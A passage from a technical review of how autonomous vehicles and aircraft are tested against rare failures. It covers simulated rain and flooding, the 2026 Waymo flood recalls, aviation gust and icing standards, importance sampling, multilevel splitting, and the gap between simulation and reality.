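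An older method deletes the lidar points that a detection network relies on most. It caused tracking failures in 69.1% of scenes but no prediction failures, and it does not account for whether real rain could remove just those points. As with interaction generators, a high failure rate therefore does not show that a weather generator is good.

The likelihoods also need careful interpretation, because the most probable single sequence that ends in failure can look nothing like typical interference. In a simpler demonstration, every lidar point on one car had a 10% chance of vanishing at each step. The search found that the most probable failure sequence removed no points in the first two steps and 15 at the third, which made the software register the car as facing the opposite way. If the car had 150 points, losing 15 at once would be ordinary, but losing none would happen at only about one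 step in seven million.

Delecki and colleagues rely on LISA's physics and on the likelihoods to keep the rain realistic. They report no comparison with recordings of real rain, although they could have used the rainy drives in nuScenes to check whether the same tracker fails in the same way. The simulated rain changes only the lidar data. The roads stay dry, the other drivers behave as they did without rain, and each step's disturbance is independent of the last. A smear of water that stays on the sensor's cover for ten seconds would be a different and probably harder test.

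### The Waymo World Model

Physical models like these alter a recording of a real street, so they can't produce a street that no car has recorded. In February 2026 Waymo introduced a world model that can generate such a street as a whole scene, together with the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would receive there. Examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado, a street on fire, and a suburban cul-de-sac under standing water with furniture floating in it.

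Engineers can control a simulation in three ways:

- **Driving actions:** they change what the car does, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead in a situation where it gave way.
- **Scene layout:** they change the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- **Language:** they describe the time of day, the weather or an entire scene in words.

Waymo's model builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Those videos show floods and tornadoes that Waymo's fleet has never encountered, but they are two-dimensional, so Waymo trained the model further to turn what it had learned from them into three-dimensional lidar data for Waymo's own sensors. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo vehicle would have recorded on the same drive.

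The transfer from video to lidar most needs checking. Many videos show flooded streets, but few cars have probably recorded one with lidar. Deep, still water may reflect lidar pulses away, so that the road is missing from the scan, or onto a nearby house, so that the house appears to extend below the ground. A model trained on little or no such data might instead generate a smooth surface, which would make the water far easier to detect than it really is.

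Waymo gave no accuracy figures with its announcement, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that there were no benchmark results or independent evaluations either. The announcement also doesn't explain whether water or snow changes how the simulated car brakes and steers. Waymo could use the dashcam feature for a fairly simple test by driving a car through real storms, giving the model only the camera video, and comparing the lidar data it generates with what the car's lidar recorded.

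Vista, a 2024 driving world model by Gao and colleagues, is smaller and older but comes with measurements. It generates video from a single front camera but no lidar data. Its main score, the Fréchet video distance, compares the statistics of generated and real videos, with lower numbers meaning a closer match. Vista scored 89.4 on nuScenes, 27% better than the best earlier driving model. People preferred its videos to those of leading general-purpose video generators in more than 70% of comparisons. To check whether the model obeyed driving commands, the researchers estimated the car's path from the generated video and compared it with the real path.

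These figures make Vista easier to judge than Waymo's model, but they are weak evidence about severe weather. The nuScenes drives are mostly ordinary, so a model could score well on them without producing a believable flood. A video can also look right to a person even if the water is the wrong depth. The fog and snow simulations have a narrower range than either world model, but researchers have tested them against real fog and snow.

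### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, about two months after Waymo showed its simulated floods, one of its cars drove into a flooded road. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. The car was empty, and nobody was hurt. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the road had a speed limit of 40 mph. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going.

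The incident shows that a company that can simulate a hazard may still have cars on the road that respond to it wrongly. It doesn't show that the world model's floods are unrealistic. The car detected the flood but slowed down when it should have stopped, so more realistic water might not have helped. Even a crude simulation could have revealed that mistake if the test had required the car to stay out of the water. Waymo has not disclosed whether it had tested this version of its driving software in simulated floods, or whether any of those tests involved a faster road rather than a cul-de-sac.

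On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This first remedy didn't change how the cars respond to water. The permanent remedy was still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

Restrictions like these work only if the company knows where it will flood. On 20 May another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that the water rose before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning and before Waymo's own triggers took effect. Within days the company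 had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). In San Antonio the car detected the flood but responded wrongly, while in Atlanta the company also failed to anticipate the storm. A test for the second problem would need realistic sequences of rainfall, forecasts and warnings, including late warnings, rather than better images of water.

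In San Francisco, by contrast, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street during a storm on November 18, blocking one of the few lanes that were still passable (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Several others also got stuck and held up traffic, and the company paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Stopping was safer for the car than driving into the water, but if a test checks only whether the car stays out of the water, a car could pass it while blocking a street.

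ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that five days later, on 23 November, Waymo suspended rides because forecasters expected heavy rain and the year's highest tides. This is a sensible use of an operational design domain, but it works only for storms that forecasters predict in time.

### Standard gusts for aircraft

Aviation has generated severe weather for much longer, mostly with simple formulas that every manufacturer has to use. To check that an airliner is strong enough, the FAA requires engineers to fly it, in calculations, through a gust that rises smoothly from zero to a peak and falls again:

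U = (U_ds/2) × (1 − cos(πs/H)).

Here U is the speed of the gust, s is how far the aircraft has flown into it, H is the distance from the gust's edge to its peak, and U_ds is the peak speed. Engineers have to try values of H from 30 to 350 feet because short and long gusts shake different parts of the structure. The peak speed increases with the sixth root of H. The table gives sea-level values for an aircraft flying at 250 knots and leaves out a correction for the aircraft's weight and maximum altitude.

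| Distance to the peak, H | Peak gust speed | Time to cross the gust |
|---|---|---|
| 30 feet | 37 feet per second | 0.14 seconds |
| 350 feet | 56 feet per second | 1.7 seconds |

At 250 knots, an upward gust of 56 feet per second raises the angle of attack by nearly eight degrees. The gust formula is a good test of wing strength, but it is not meant to simulate flight through a storm, where one gust follows another.

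For continuous turbulence, engineers use random models. The Dryden model is popular in flight simulators because it is easy to compute. For gusts along the direction of flight, each new value depends on the last one:

next gust = a × current gust + σ × √(1 − a²) × z, with a = e^(−VΔt/L).

V is the aircraft's speed, Δt is the time step, and L is the length over which gusts stay similar, which is 1,750 feet in the standard model except at low altitude. The number σ sets the strength of the turbulence, and z is a new random draw at each step. At 250 feet per second with a one-second time step, a is 0.87, so each second's gust is 87% of the previous one plus a new random part.

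This makes the Dryden model well suited to adaptive stress testing, because the search can choose z at every step and score it as an independent draw while the gusts remain correlated over time, as in real air. With a fixed σ, however, the gusts follow a normal distribution, whereas real turbulence comes in patches and produces very strong gusts more often. The model's likelihoods may therefore make a severe gust seem much rarer than it is.

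### Ice and thunderstorms

For icing, the FAA specifies clouds by their temperature, droplet size and water content. One of its standard clouds is 17.4 nautical miles across. If the cloud holds half a gram of water per cubic metre, an aircraft crossing it sweeps through about 16 kilograms of water for each square metre of its front surface. If half of that water hits the surface and freezes, the ice will be about nine millimetres thick.

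The shape of the ice matters more than its weight because a rough ridge on the front of a wing can cause a stall at a normal flying speed. Programs such as NASA's LEWICE calculate where droplets land and freeze, then repeat the calculation as the growing ice changes the airflow. Engineers can attach copies of the resulting shapes to a wind tunnel model or a real aircraft, and use the measured lift and drag in a flight simulator. The three tasks are separate, in that the standard defines the cloud, the ice program calculates the blocked probe or misshapen wing, and the measurements show the effect on motion.

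A fixed list of icing conditions for testing can be incomplete. The FAA's original list covers small liquid droplets but not freezing rain or ice crystals, the kind of ice that blocked the probes on Air France 447. Before the agency added conditions for both in 2014, a manufacturer could have tested the full range of listed conditions without testing in freezing rain or ice crystals.

Thunderstorms are also dangerous near the ground because of microbursts, columns of sinking air that spread out when they hit the surface. An aircraft that flies through one first meets a headwind, then sinking air, then a tailwind that robs it of airspeed. Engineers summarise the danger with the F-factor:

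F = (rate at which the tailwind grows ÷ g) + (speed of the sinking air ÷ airspeed).

If the tailwind grows by 1 metre per second every second, while the air sinks at 5 metres per second and the aircraft flies at 75 metres per second, F is 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.17. An aircraft whose engines could normally push it up a 15% slope at that speed can then no longer hold both its height and its airspeed.

NASA used a detailed physical model to reconstruct several such storms, including the one that brought down Delta flight 191 at Dallas in 1985. Manufacturers could then test windshear-warning radar on simulated storms that matched real accidents. This approach is more realistic than a single formula, but it yields only a few storms.

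### Sampling extreme weather with learned models

Learned weather models could supply far more variety. Forecasters have long run ensembles, sets of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions, to see the different ways the weather might develop. Ordinary ensembles contain only about 50 forecasts because each takes a lot of supercomputer time. GenCast, a diffusion model that Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, produces a 15-day global forecast in about eight minutes on one specialised chip.

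Mahesh and colleagues used another learned model to generate 7,424 forecasts for each day of summer 2023. If a storm has a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring on a given day, there is about a 5% chance that any of 50 forecasts will include it. With 7,424 forecasts, about seven would be expected to include it, so engineers could study several versions of the storm.

Generating more samples helps only if the model gives extreme weather roughly the right probability, and the evidence on this is mixed. GenCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based ensemble on 97% of the measures its developers tested, and it also forecast extreme heat, cold and wind better. But most of the extremes in those tests were of kinds already present in its 40 years of training data.

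Sun and colleagues (2025) removed all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, a learned weather model. The model then predicted weaker storms when it should have forecast category 5 ones. It did better when strong storms were missing from only one ocean, apparently because it could learn from those in others. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that several leading learned models were less accurate than a physics-based one for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and tended to underestimate by how much the records would be broken. Both studies examined models that make single forecasts. Ensembles may do somewhat better, but they learn from much the same historical data. An engineer who wants a storm worse than any on record should not rely on a learned model alone.

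Aviation safety tests don't appear to use these ensembles yet. The FAA's gust and icing rules prescribe fixed conditions, and the encounter models for collision avoidance come from radar tracks rather than generated weather. Scale is another obstacle, because GenCast divides the world into squares about 28 kilometres wide and forecasts in 12-hour steps, while a microburst is less than four kilometres across and lasts a few minutes.

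The ensembles would be more useful for choosing where and when a storm happens. A learned model could generate thousands of versions of a stormy afternoon over a busy airport. A physical model could then add microbursts and ice to the worst of them, and the Dryden model could add gusts. Traffic simulations could then test how many aircraft turn towards the same gap between storms.

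## Can simulated failures be turned into real failure rates?

Engineers can turn simulated failures into a failure rate if they know how often each disturbance occurs in reality and correct for simulating dangerous ones more often than they occur. The mathematics is sound, and researchers have checked it against known answers. But the result is the failure rate of a simulated vehicle in a simulated world. It will be close to the real rate on the road or in the air only if the models of traffic, weather and sensors are accurate, and there is far less evidence that they are.

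### Why finding a failure does not give its rate

A search such as adaptive stress testing finds individual sequences of disturbances that end in failure. The failure rate is the total probability of all such sequences, so it can't be calculated from one sequence alone, even the most likely one.

The direct way to measure the rate is plain sampling, also called Monte Carlo simulation. The program draws disturbances as often as they occur in reality, runs the simulator N times and counts the failures. If the true failure probability is p, the relative error of the result is about

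√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np).

Np is the expected number of failures, so estimating the failure rate with an error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If the car fails once in a million runs, that requires about 100 million runs.

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated lunar lander that misses its landing pad about once in 1.8 million attempts. Collecting 1,000 of these failures by plain sampling took two billion runs, the equivalent of 520 days on a single processor core. The lander simulation is very simple, and a simulation that also generates camera and lidar data would take far longer.

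### Importance sampling

Importance sampling saves runs by simulating dangerous disturbances more often than they occur and giving each resulting failure less weight. Engineers choose a proposal, which is the distribution from which the program draws disturbances, and calculate

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

Here f is 1 if a run ends in failure and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the real-world probability of the run's disturbances, and q(x) is their probability under the proposal.

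Suppose a car crashes only if another driver cuts in very late, which happens on one trip in 10,000. Plain sampling would need about a million runs to estimate this rate with an error of 10%. If the proposal puts a late cut-in into half of all runs, each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A hundred runs will contain about 50 crashes, and the estimate is

50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001.

This is correct, and its error is also about 10%, after 100 runs instead of a million.

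Suppose low sun makes the car crash on another three trips in 10,000, so the true rate is 0.0004. The engineers did not expect this, and their proposal includes low sun in only one run in a million. A hundred runs will almost certainly contain none, so the estimate stays near 0.0001, a quarter of the true rate. The calculated error is still 10%, so the engineers have no sign that the estimate is wrong. About one in 10,000 such experiments will include a low-sun crash. Its weight is 0.0003/0.000001 = 300, and dividing that by the hundred runs gives an estimated crash probability of about 3, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

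Statisticians call the method unbiased because its estimates average out to the right answer over many experiments. A single experiment, however, usually gives an estimate that is too low, and occasionally one that is far too high. Drawing some runs from the real-world probabilities partly fixes this. If one run in ten is drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10, but a low-sun crash would still turn up only about once in 32,000 runs.

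Long simulations are harder still, because the program draws new disturbances at every step and the weight of the run is the product of the weights at each step. Over 200 steps, a weight of 1.1 at every step multiplies to about 190 million, and a weight of 0.9 to less than one billionth. A few runs can then dominate the estimate, so a proposal distribution that works well for a two-second cut-in may be useless for a whole trip.

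### Splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting needs no proposal. It divides a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. For two aircraft on crossing paths, it works as follows:

1. The program runs 1,000 encounters and records how close the aircraft come in each.
2. It keeps the closest 100 and notes the distance that all of them reached.
3. It starts 1,000 new runs from the moments when those 100 reached that distance, with fresh disturbances.
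4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until some of the runs end in a near mid-air collision.

The estimate is the product of the fractions that passed each stage. With eight stages of one in ten, it is 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. If the stages are independent, each adds

(1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009

to the squared relative error. Eight stages add up to 0.072, and the square root of that is about 27%. The whole calculation takes 8,000 runs, while plain sampling would need about 1.4 billion for the same precision.

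In practice the error is larger, because many of the later runs descend from the same earlier run and resemble each other. The distance between the aircraft can also be a poor measure of which runs are likely to end in a collision. If a collision depends on a sharp turn in the last ten seconds, the aircraft may be far apart until then, and the early stages will discard the runs that could have led to it. The simulator must also be able to resume from the middle of a run or, as with the compiled version of ACAS X, replay the steps up to that point.

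In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), a splitting algorithm did clearly better than plain sampling on a rare collision between automated cars changing lanes, where one car reacts after a random delay.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Designing a good proposal distribution by hand is hard for a car in traffic because many other drivers make decisions at every moment. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to design it. Most of the simulated drivers behave as in recorded traffic. The network sets the probability that the most threatening driver makes a dangerous move, and importance sampling corrects the result for this change.

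Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this task because almost nothing in normal traffic affects whether a crash happens. Dense reinforcement learning uses an estimate of the crash risk over the next second or so to identify uneventful moments, removes them from the training data, and joins the remaining moments together. In an experiment where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 80.5% of complete runs and 99.3% of all time steps. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

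The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
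| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the 400-metre highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as common with the trained traffic, but the number of tests needed fell only by a factor of 2,100. This is because the crashes had very unequal weights, which made them less informative than the same number of equally weighted crashes.

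As a check, the researchers also simulated 234 million runs in natural traffic, and the two crash rates agreed. Those runs would contain about 37 crashes, so the check could not have detected a difference of 20%. A variant of the method that trained on data from its own current proposal caused more and more crashes during training but still underestimated the crash rate, so a proposal that produces many crashes can still give a poor estimate.

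The track tests used a Lincoln sedan with Autoware, an open-source driving system, but every other vehicle was virtual. The tests included real steering and braking but didn't measure whether the sensors would have detected real traffic. Nobody could drive 25 million tests in natural traffic to check the result. The method varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so it left out weather.

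### Learned proposals and known answers

Later methods train a proposal that depends on the simulation's state at each step. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, tested one such method on four systems whose failure rates they had measured with ten million plain runs each. The table gives the average size of the error over ten trials of 50,000 runs each.

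| Simulated system | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall to either side, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way. It therefore missed half of the failures and estimated the failure rate at about half its true value, with little variation between trials. The same mistake occurred in the low-sun example. The state-dependent proposal's 6% error is about as small as this comparison can detect, because ten million runs contain only about 200 pendulum failures, which leaves the "true" rate uncertain by about 7%.

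For much rarer failures, exact probabilities are available only for problems simple enough to solve by hand. In Lipkis and Agogino's landing problem, the aircraft makes no corrections, and the exact probability of missing the runway is 4.02 × 10⁻¹³. Plain sampling would produce about one failure in 2.5 trillion runs. Their method estimated 3.25 × 10⁻¹³ from ten million runs, which is 19% too low. The calculated standard error was 42% of the estimate, so an error of this size is unsurprising. They warn that estimates are consistently too low when the network is not fully trained. They suggest adding a batch of plain runs, because even a batch without failures sets an upper limit on the failure probability, as in the 3/N rule.

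Waymo's researchers have applied similar ideas to real driving records. In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) started with 44,911 short recordings, each of which a simulator had replayed in 32 different ways. They set the threshold for a near-accident so that 1% of the recordings qualified. A statistical model learned from a few dozen recordings which others were likely to be dangerous. For some of them, it used a version of the simulation that needed less computing. A sample of about 2,200 recordings chosen this way contained 51% of the near-accidents, compared with 5% for plain sampling. The variance of the estimated rate was about 15 times lower, so plain sampling would have needed about 15 times as many runs to be as precise. This helps a company that tests every software release, but the near-accidents in this test,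 at 1% of recordings, were not very rare.

Diffusion models can generate many kinds of failures. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues trained one to produce disturbances that bring a system as close to failure as requested, then repeatedly retrained it on the runs that came closest. For the F-16, they measured how many of 1,000 known failures had a generated failure nearby. The diffusion model covered 98%, the cross-entropy method 34%, and adaptive stress testing 0.2%. Adaptive stress testing covered so few because it looks for the single most likely failure. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that a diffusion model also matched known failures better than the cross-entropy method in driving scenarios.

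These methods produce examples of failures but not a failure rate. To calculate the rate, engineers would need q(x) for each run, which is difficult to get from a diffusion model but easy to get from a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is a neural network that uses reversible steps to turn simple random numbers into complicated ones. In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) searched for a proposal among the simple numbers, which are easier to explore, and tested this on simulated racing and aircraft ground-collision avoidance. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) starts with a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, which is stable but crude, and refines it with a flow. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines several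 flows. Better proposals make engineers less likely to miss a failure mode, but engineers still can't tell from the estimate alone whether they have missed one.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and a fleet can record them without a simulator. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record, is one way to extrapolate from near misses to crashes.

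For each encounter, engineers take the shortest time to collision, which is the time left before impact if both vehicles kept their speed and course. They select the encounters in which it fell below a threshold, such as one second, and measure how far below it went. If the threshold is strict enough, the theory predicts that the chance of going more than y seconds below it is about

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

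The parameter σ sets the scale, and ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). With a threshold of one second, y = 1 corresponds to a crash.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 near misses under one second per million miles, and σ is 0.2 seconds:

| ξ | Share of near misses that become crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0% | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 1 |
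| 0 | 0.7% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 17 |

Engineers can estimate ξ only to within about 0.2 from 100 near misses, so the same data could fit both a fleet that never crashes and one that crashes 17 times per million miles. With 10,000 near misses, the margin shrinks to about 0.02, which makes the method much more useful.

More data does not help if crashes and near misses have different causes. The theory suits the Potomac collision, which was a closer version of the near misses that helicopters and airliners often had there. It doesn't suit a car that reacts well to every vehicle it detects but occasionally fails to detect a lorry, because its near misses would all involve vehicles it had detected and would contain no information about the detection failure.

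### When the assumed disturbances are wrong

More simulation makes an estimate more precise, but *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not remove systematic errors in the model. These errors can greatly distort estimates for rare events. Suppose a system fails only if a normally distributed sensor error exceeds six standard deviations, which has a probability of about one in a billion. If the real sensor's standard deviation is 10% larger than the model's, the probability of exceeding the same threshold is about one in 40 million, or 25 times higher.

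Engineers have to estimate the probabilities of traffic situations from recorded driving. In *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025) found that normalizing flows can measure the uncertainty in the estimated risk more precisely than kernel density estimation, the traditional method, which smooths the data around each recorded case. But neither method can give the probability of a situation missing from the recordings.

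Pilots often don't behave as simulations assume. Simulations of TCAS usually have pilots obey a resolution advisory after about five seconds. In 2007, Kuchar and Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory checked this assumption against radar recordings of pilots whom TCAS had told to climb. Only 13% responded as quickly and strongly as assumed, and 24% moved in the opposite direction. A simulation in which every pilot obeys perfectly therefore underestimates the collision risk, however many encounters it includes.

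### When simulated sensors and vehicles are wrong

The best evidence about a simulator comes from running the same test in simulation and in reality. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small model car around indoor courses with obstacles and repeated the runs with a simulated copy. They also tried two mixed setups, in which the real car drove with either fully simulated sensor data or real sensor data with virtual objects added. They tested two driving systems, an end-to-end network that used a camera and a modular system that used lidar.

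| Driving system and course | Real failures | Simulation only | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

On the harder course, the simulation overstated how often the end-to-end network failed and understated how often the other driving system did, so no single correction factor could fix both failure rates. The end-to-end network had trained on real camera images, which may explain why it failed with simulated ones.

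To find out why the modular system failed only in reality, the researchers replaced its lidar-based detections with the exact positions of the obstacles. The real and simulated cars then both completed all eight runs, so the failures came from perception. The simulation also made left turns about 45% too tight, but this did not cause the failures. The study had few runs, and a model car in a laboratory differs greatly from a robotaxi, so the study is better evidence that such mismatches occur than of how common they are.

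Some estimates come from simulations that leave out sensors. *TeraSim* (2025) estimates that Autoware's planner crashes 4.16 times per 1,000 miles in simulated traffic, about 2,000 times the average human rate. The planner received the exact positions of the surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights. The figure may be a fair measure of the planner's performance, but it can't include crashes that begin with a missed detection.

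Errors in a car's simulated movement probably matter most in emergencies. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) explains that small errors that make no difference in city driving can send a car far off its path when its tyres are close to losing grip. Hard braking and swerving also bring an ordinary car's tyres close to losing grip.

Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator may be good enough to test planning but not perception or hardware timing. They said lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour were especially hard to reproduce.

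Researchers have so far paid more attention to improving simulators than to checking whether simulated passes and failures match real ones. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, 76% of which tried to reduce it. Only 61 studies measured more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes, and three measured all four. Even those three may not show whether a difference in sensor data changes a pass into a failure. The reviewers recommend running matched tests in simulation and reality, then counting both the failures that occur only in simulation and those that occur only in reality.

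Such tests would be valuable, but they can't confirm very small failure rates. If a car passes 100 tests in simulation and then passes the same tests on the track, up to 3% of simulated passes could still be failures in reality under the 3/N rule. That limit is 30,000 times a simulated failure rate of one in a million. The matched tests can show that the simulator is roughly right in the situations they cover, but engineers need other arguments for any claim beyond that.

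### Could a simulator have represented the recent failures?

Most of the simulators described so far model one tested car and the traffic around it. The fleet stoppages and Waymo's 2026 recalls are reasonable cases for testing what such a simulator can represent.

| Event | What a one-car simulator could represent | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan stoppage | A car that loses its link and stops in a fast lane | At least 100 cars stopping together |
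| San Francisco blackout | A car that waits for advice at a dark traffic light | The queue of requests that made the wait so long |
| Flooded roads | A car that detects water and drives on | How often a road floods before any warning |
| Closed lanes and construction zones | A car that drives between the cones | Several cars making the same mistake on one day |
| Hand signals | A car that misjudges an officer's directions | Little, if the simulator includes gestures |

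If Baidu's cars did lose their connection to a server, a simulator that cut the connection at random moments could have shown a car stopping on an elevated expressway, which by itself would have been a good reason to change the software. But a simulator of one car doesn't model the server that the cars share, so it could not have predicted that many cars would stop at once. Engineers who multiplied the simulated failure rate by the size of the fleet would have expected scattered stops on different days.

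The blackout is harder to represent because a simulator of one car has no queue of requests, so it would have to draw the waiting time from a distribution. If engineers had fitted that distribution to ordinary days, importance sampling would have given a wait of many minutes almost no weight.

The definition of failure can also exclude such events. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a simulator whose drivers make mistakes at rates fitted to several years of Michigan crash data, so its crash rates have an unusually firm basis. But the study excludes runs in which the tested car gets stuck. That is sensible for estimating crashes, since the simulator may have caused the car to get stuck, but it would have excluded the behaviour that blocked San Francisco's streets.

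A one-car simulator could have represented the central mistake in each of the recalls. But it would have found the mistakes only if it counted driving into a closed lane or deep water as a failure even without a collision. A simulator that gives the planner exact information would also have missed the cases in which Waymo's software did not recognise a construction zone. Estimating the failure rates would also have required data on how often cars encounter closed ramps, floods and officers directing traffic.

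Engineers could represent the fleet failures by linking two simulators. The detailed simulator would measure how often a single car needs remote help at a junction where the traffic lights have lost power, and how long it blocks the road. The simpler one would move hundreds of these cars through a city, with one queue for the remote assistants and one server that all the cars depend on. Engineers could estimate the frequency of power cuts from utility records. Too few server failures have stopped a whole fleet to estimate their frequency in a similar way, so the model could only show how much harm one would do.

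## What should a vehicle do when such a failure comes, and what do regulators require?

When a car loses a sensor or its communication link, or its driving system's confidence falls too low, it can continue with reduced ability, pull off the road, or stop where it is. The best choice depends on the failure and the type of road. On a fast road, stopping immediately is often the most dangerous option.

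### Carry on, pull over or stop

A car whose left-hand camera has failed can usually continue slowly using its lidar, as long as it avoids manoeuvres that need the camera, such as moving into the lane on the left. A car that has lost only its communication link should head for a legal parking space and avoid junctions where it might need remote help. If a car can't reliably identify what its sensors detect, it can slow down and leave more room, and the sensors may have a better view a few seconds later.

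If a car loses all its sensors or its main computer, it can only brake along a path that it planned earlier. A backup computer can store such a path and renew it several times a second. Braking gently from 67 mph, at 3 m/s², takes ten seconds and 150 metres, and the car cannot respond to anything that enters the path in that time.

Pulling over can also do harm. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but hit her too. According to Cruise's recall filing, the software mistook the collision for a side impact, so it tried to pull out of traffic. The car dragged her about 20 feet when it should have stayed where it was.

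### Why stopping is riskier on a motorway

A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 110 metres from 67 mph. A crash at the higher speed also involves seven times as much energy. The invented figures below show how speed changes the choice for a car that could reach a safe place two miles ahead, assuming a normal crash rate of four per million miles.

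| | City street | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles that approach in the same lane during a 30-minute stop | 150 | 600 |
| Share of drivers who notice the stopped car too late | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of a crash if the car stops in its lane | 0.015% | 0.6% |
| Chance of a crash over two more miles with no fault | 0.0008% | 0.0008% |
| Carrying on is safer if the fault multiplies the crash rate by less than | 19 | 750 |

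A car that is ten times as dangerous as usual should keep driving, whether it is on a city street or a motorway. One that is 100 times as dangerous should stop on a city street, but on a motorway it should exit before stopping. A car that can't see at all should stop on either road.

The example counts only crashes, so it understates the harm of stopping on a city street, where a stationary car may also delay an ambulance, as happened during the San Francisco blackout. On the motorway, passengers may face the choice that people in Wuhan faced, between sitting in a stationary car and stepping out into fast traffic. Driving on very slowly would not solve the problem there either, because at 35 mph the car would still have traffic closing on it from behind at more than 30 mph.

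### How software notices bad inputs

All of these choices depend on the car knowing that something is wrong. Limits on plausible values catch only crude errors, such as an impossible speed. A better check predicts each reading from the previous ones and from other sensors, then calculates

z = |measured value − predicted value| / σ,

where σ is the usual size of the difference. If the wheels and the lidar normally agree on the car's speed to within 0.2 metres per second and suddenly differ by 1.0, z is 5, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

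Aircraft receivers use a similar check on satellite signals. A fifth satellite gives them one more equation than they need to calculate position and time. If the five measurements are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, and with a sixth satellite the receiver can identify which one. The American standard for these receivers allows one missed fault in 1,000 and about one false alert in three million independent checks. The check works well when a single satellite is faulty, but it is much weaker against a spoofer who imitates all the satellites consistently, because the false measurements then agree.

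Unfamiliar scenes are harder to detect, since every sensor may be working. A neural network's own confidence is a poor guide because networks are often confident about things they have never seen. One alternative measures how far a scene lies from the training data:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

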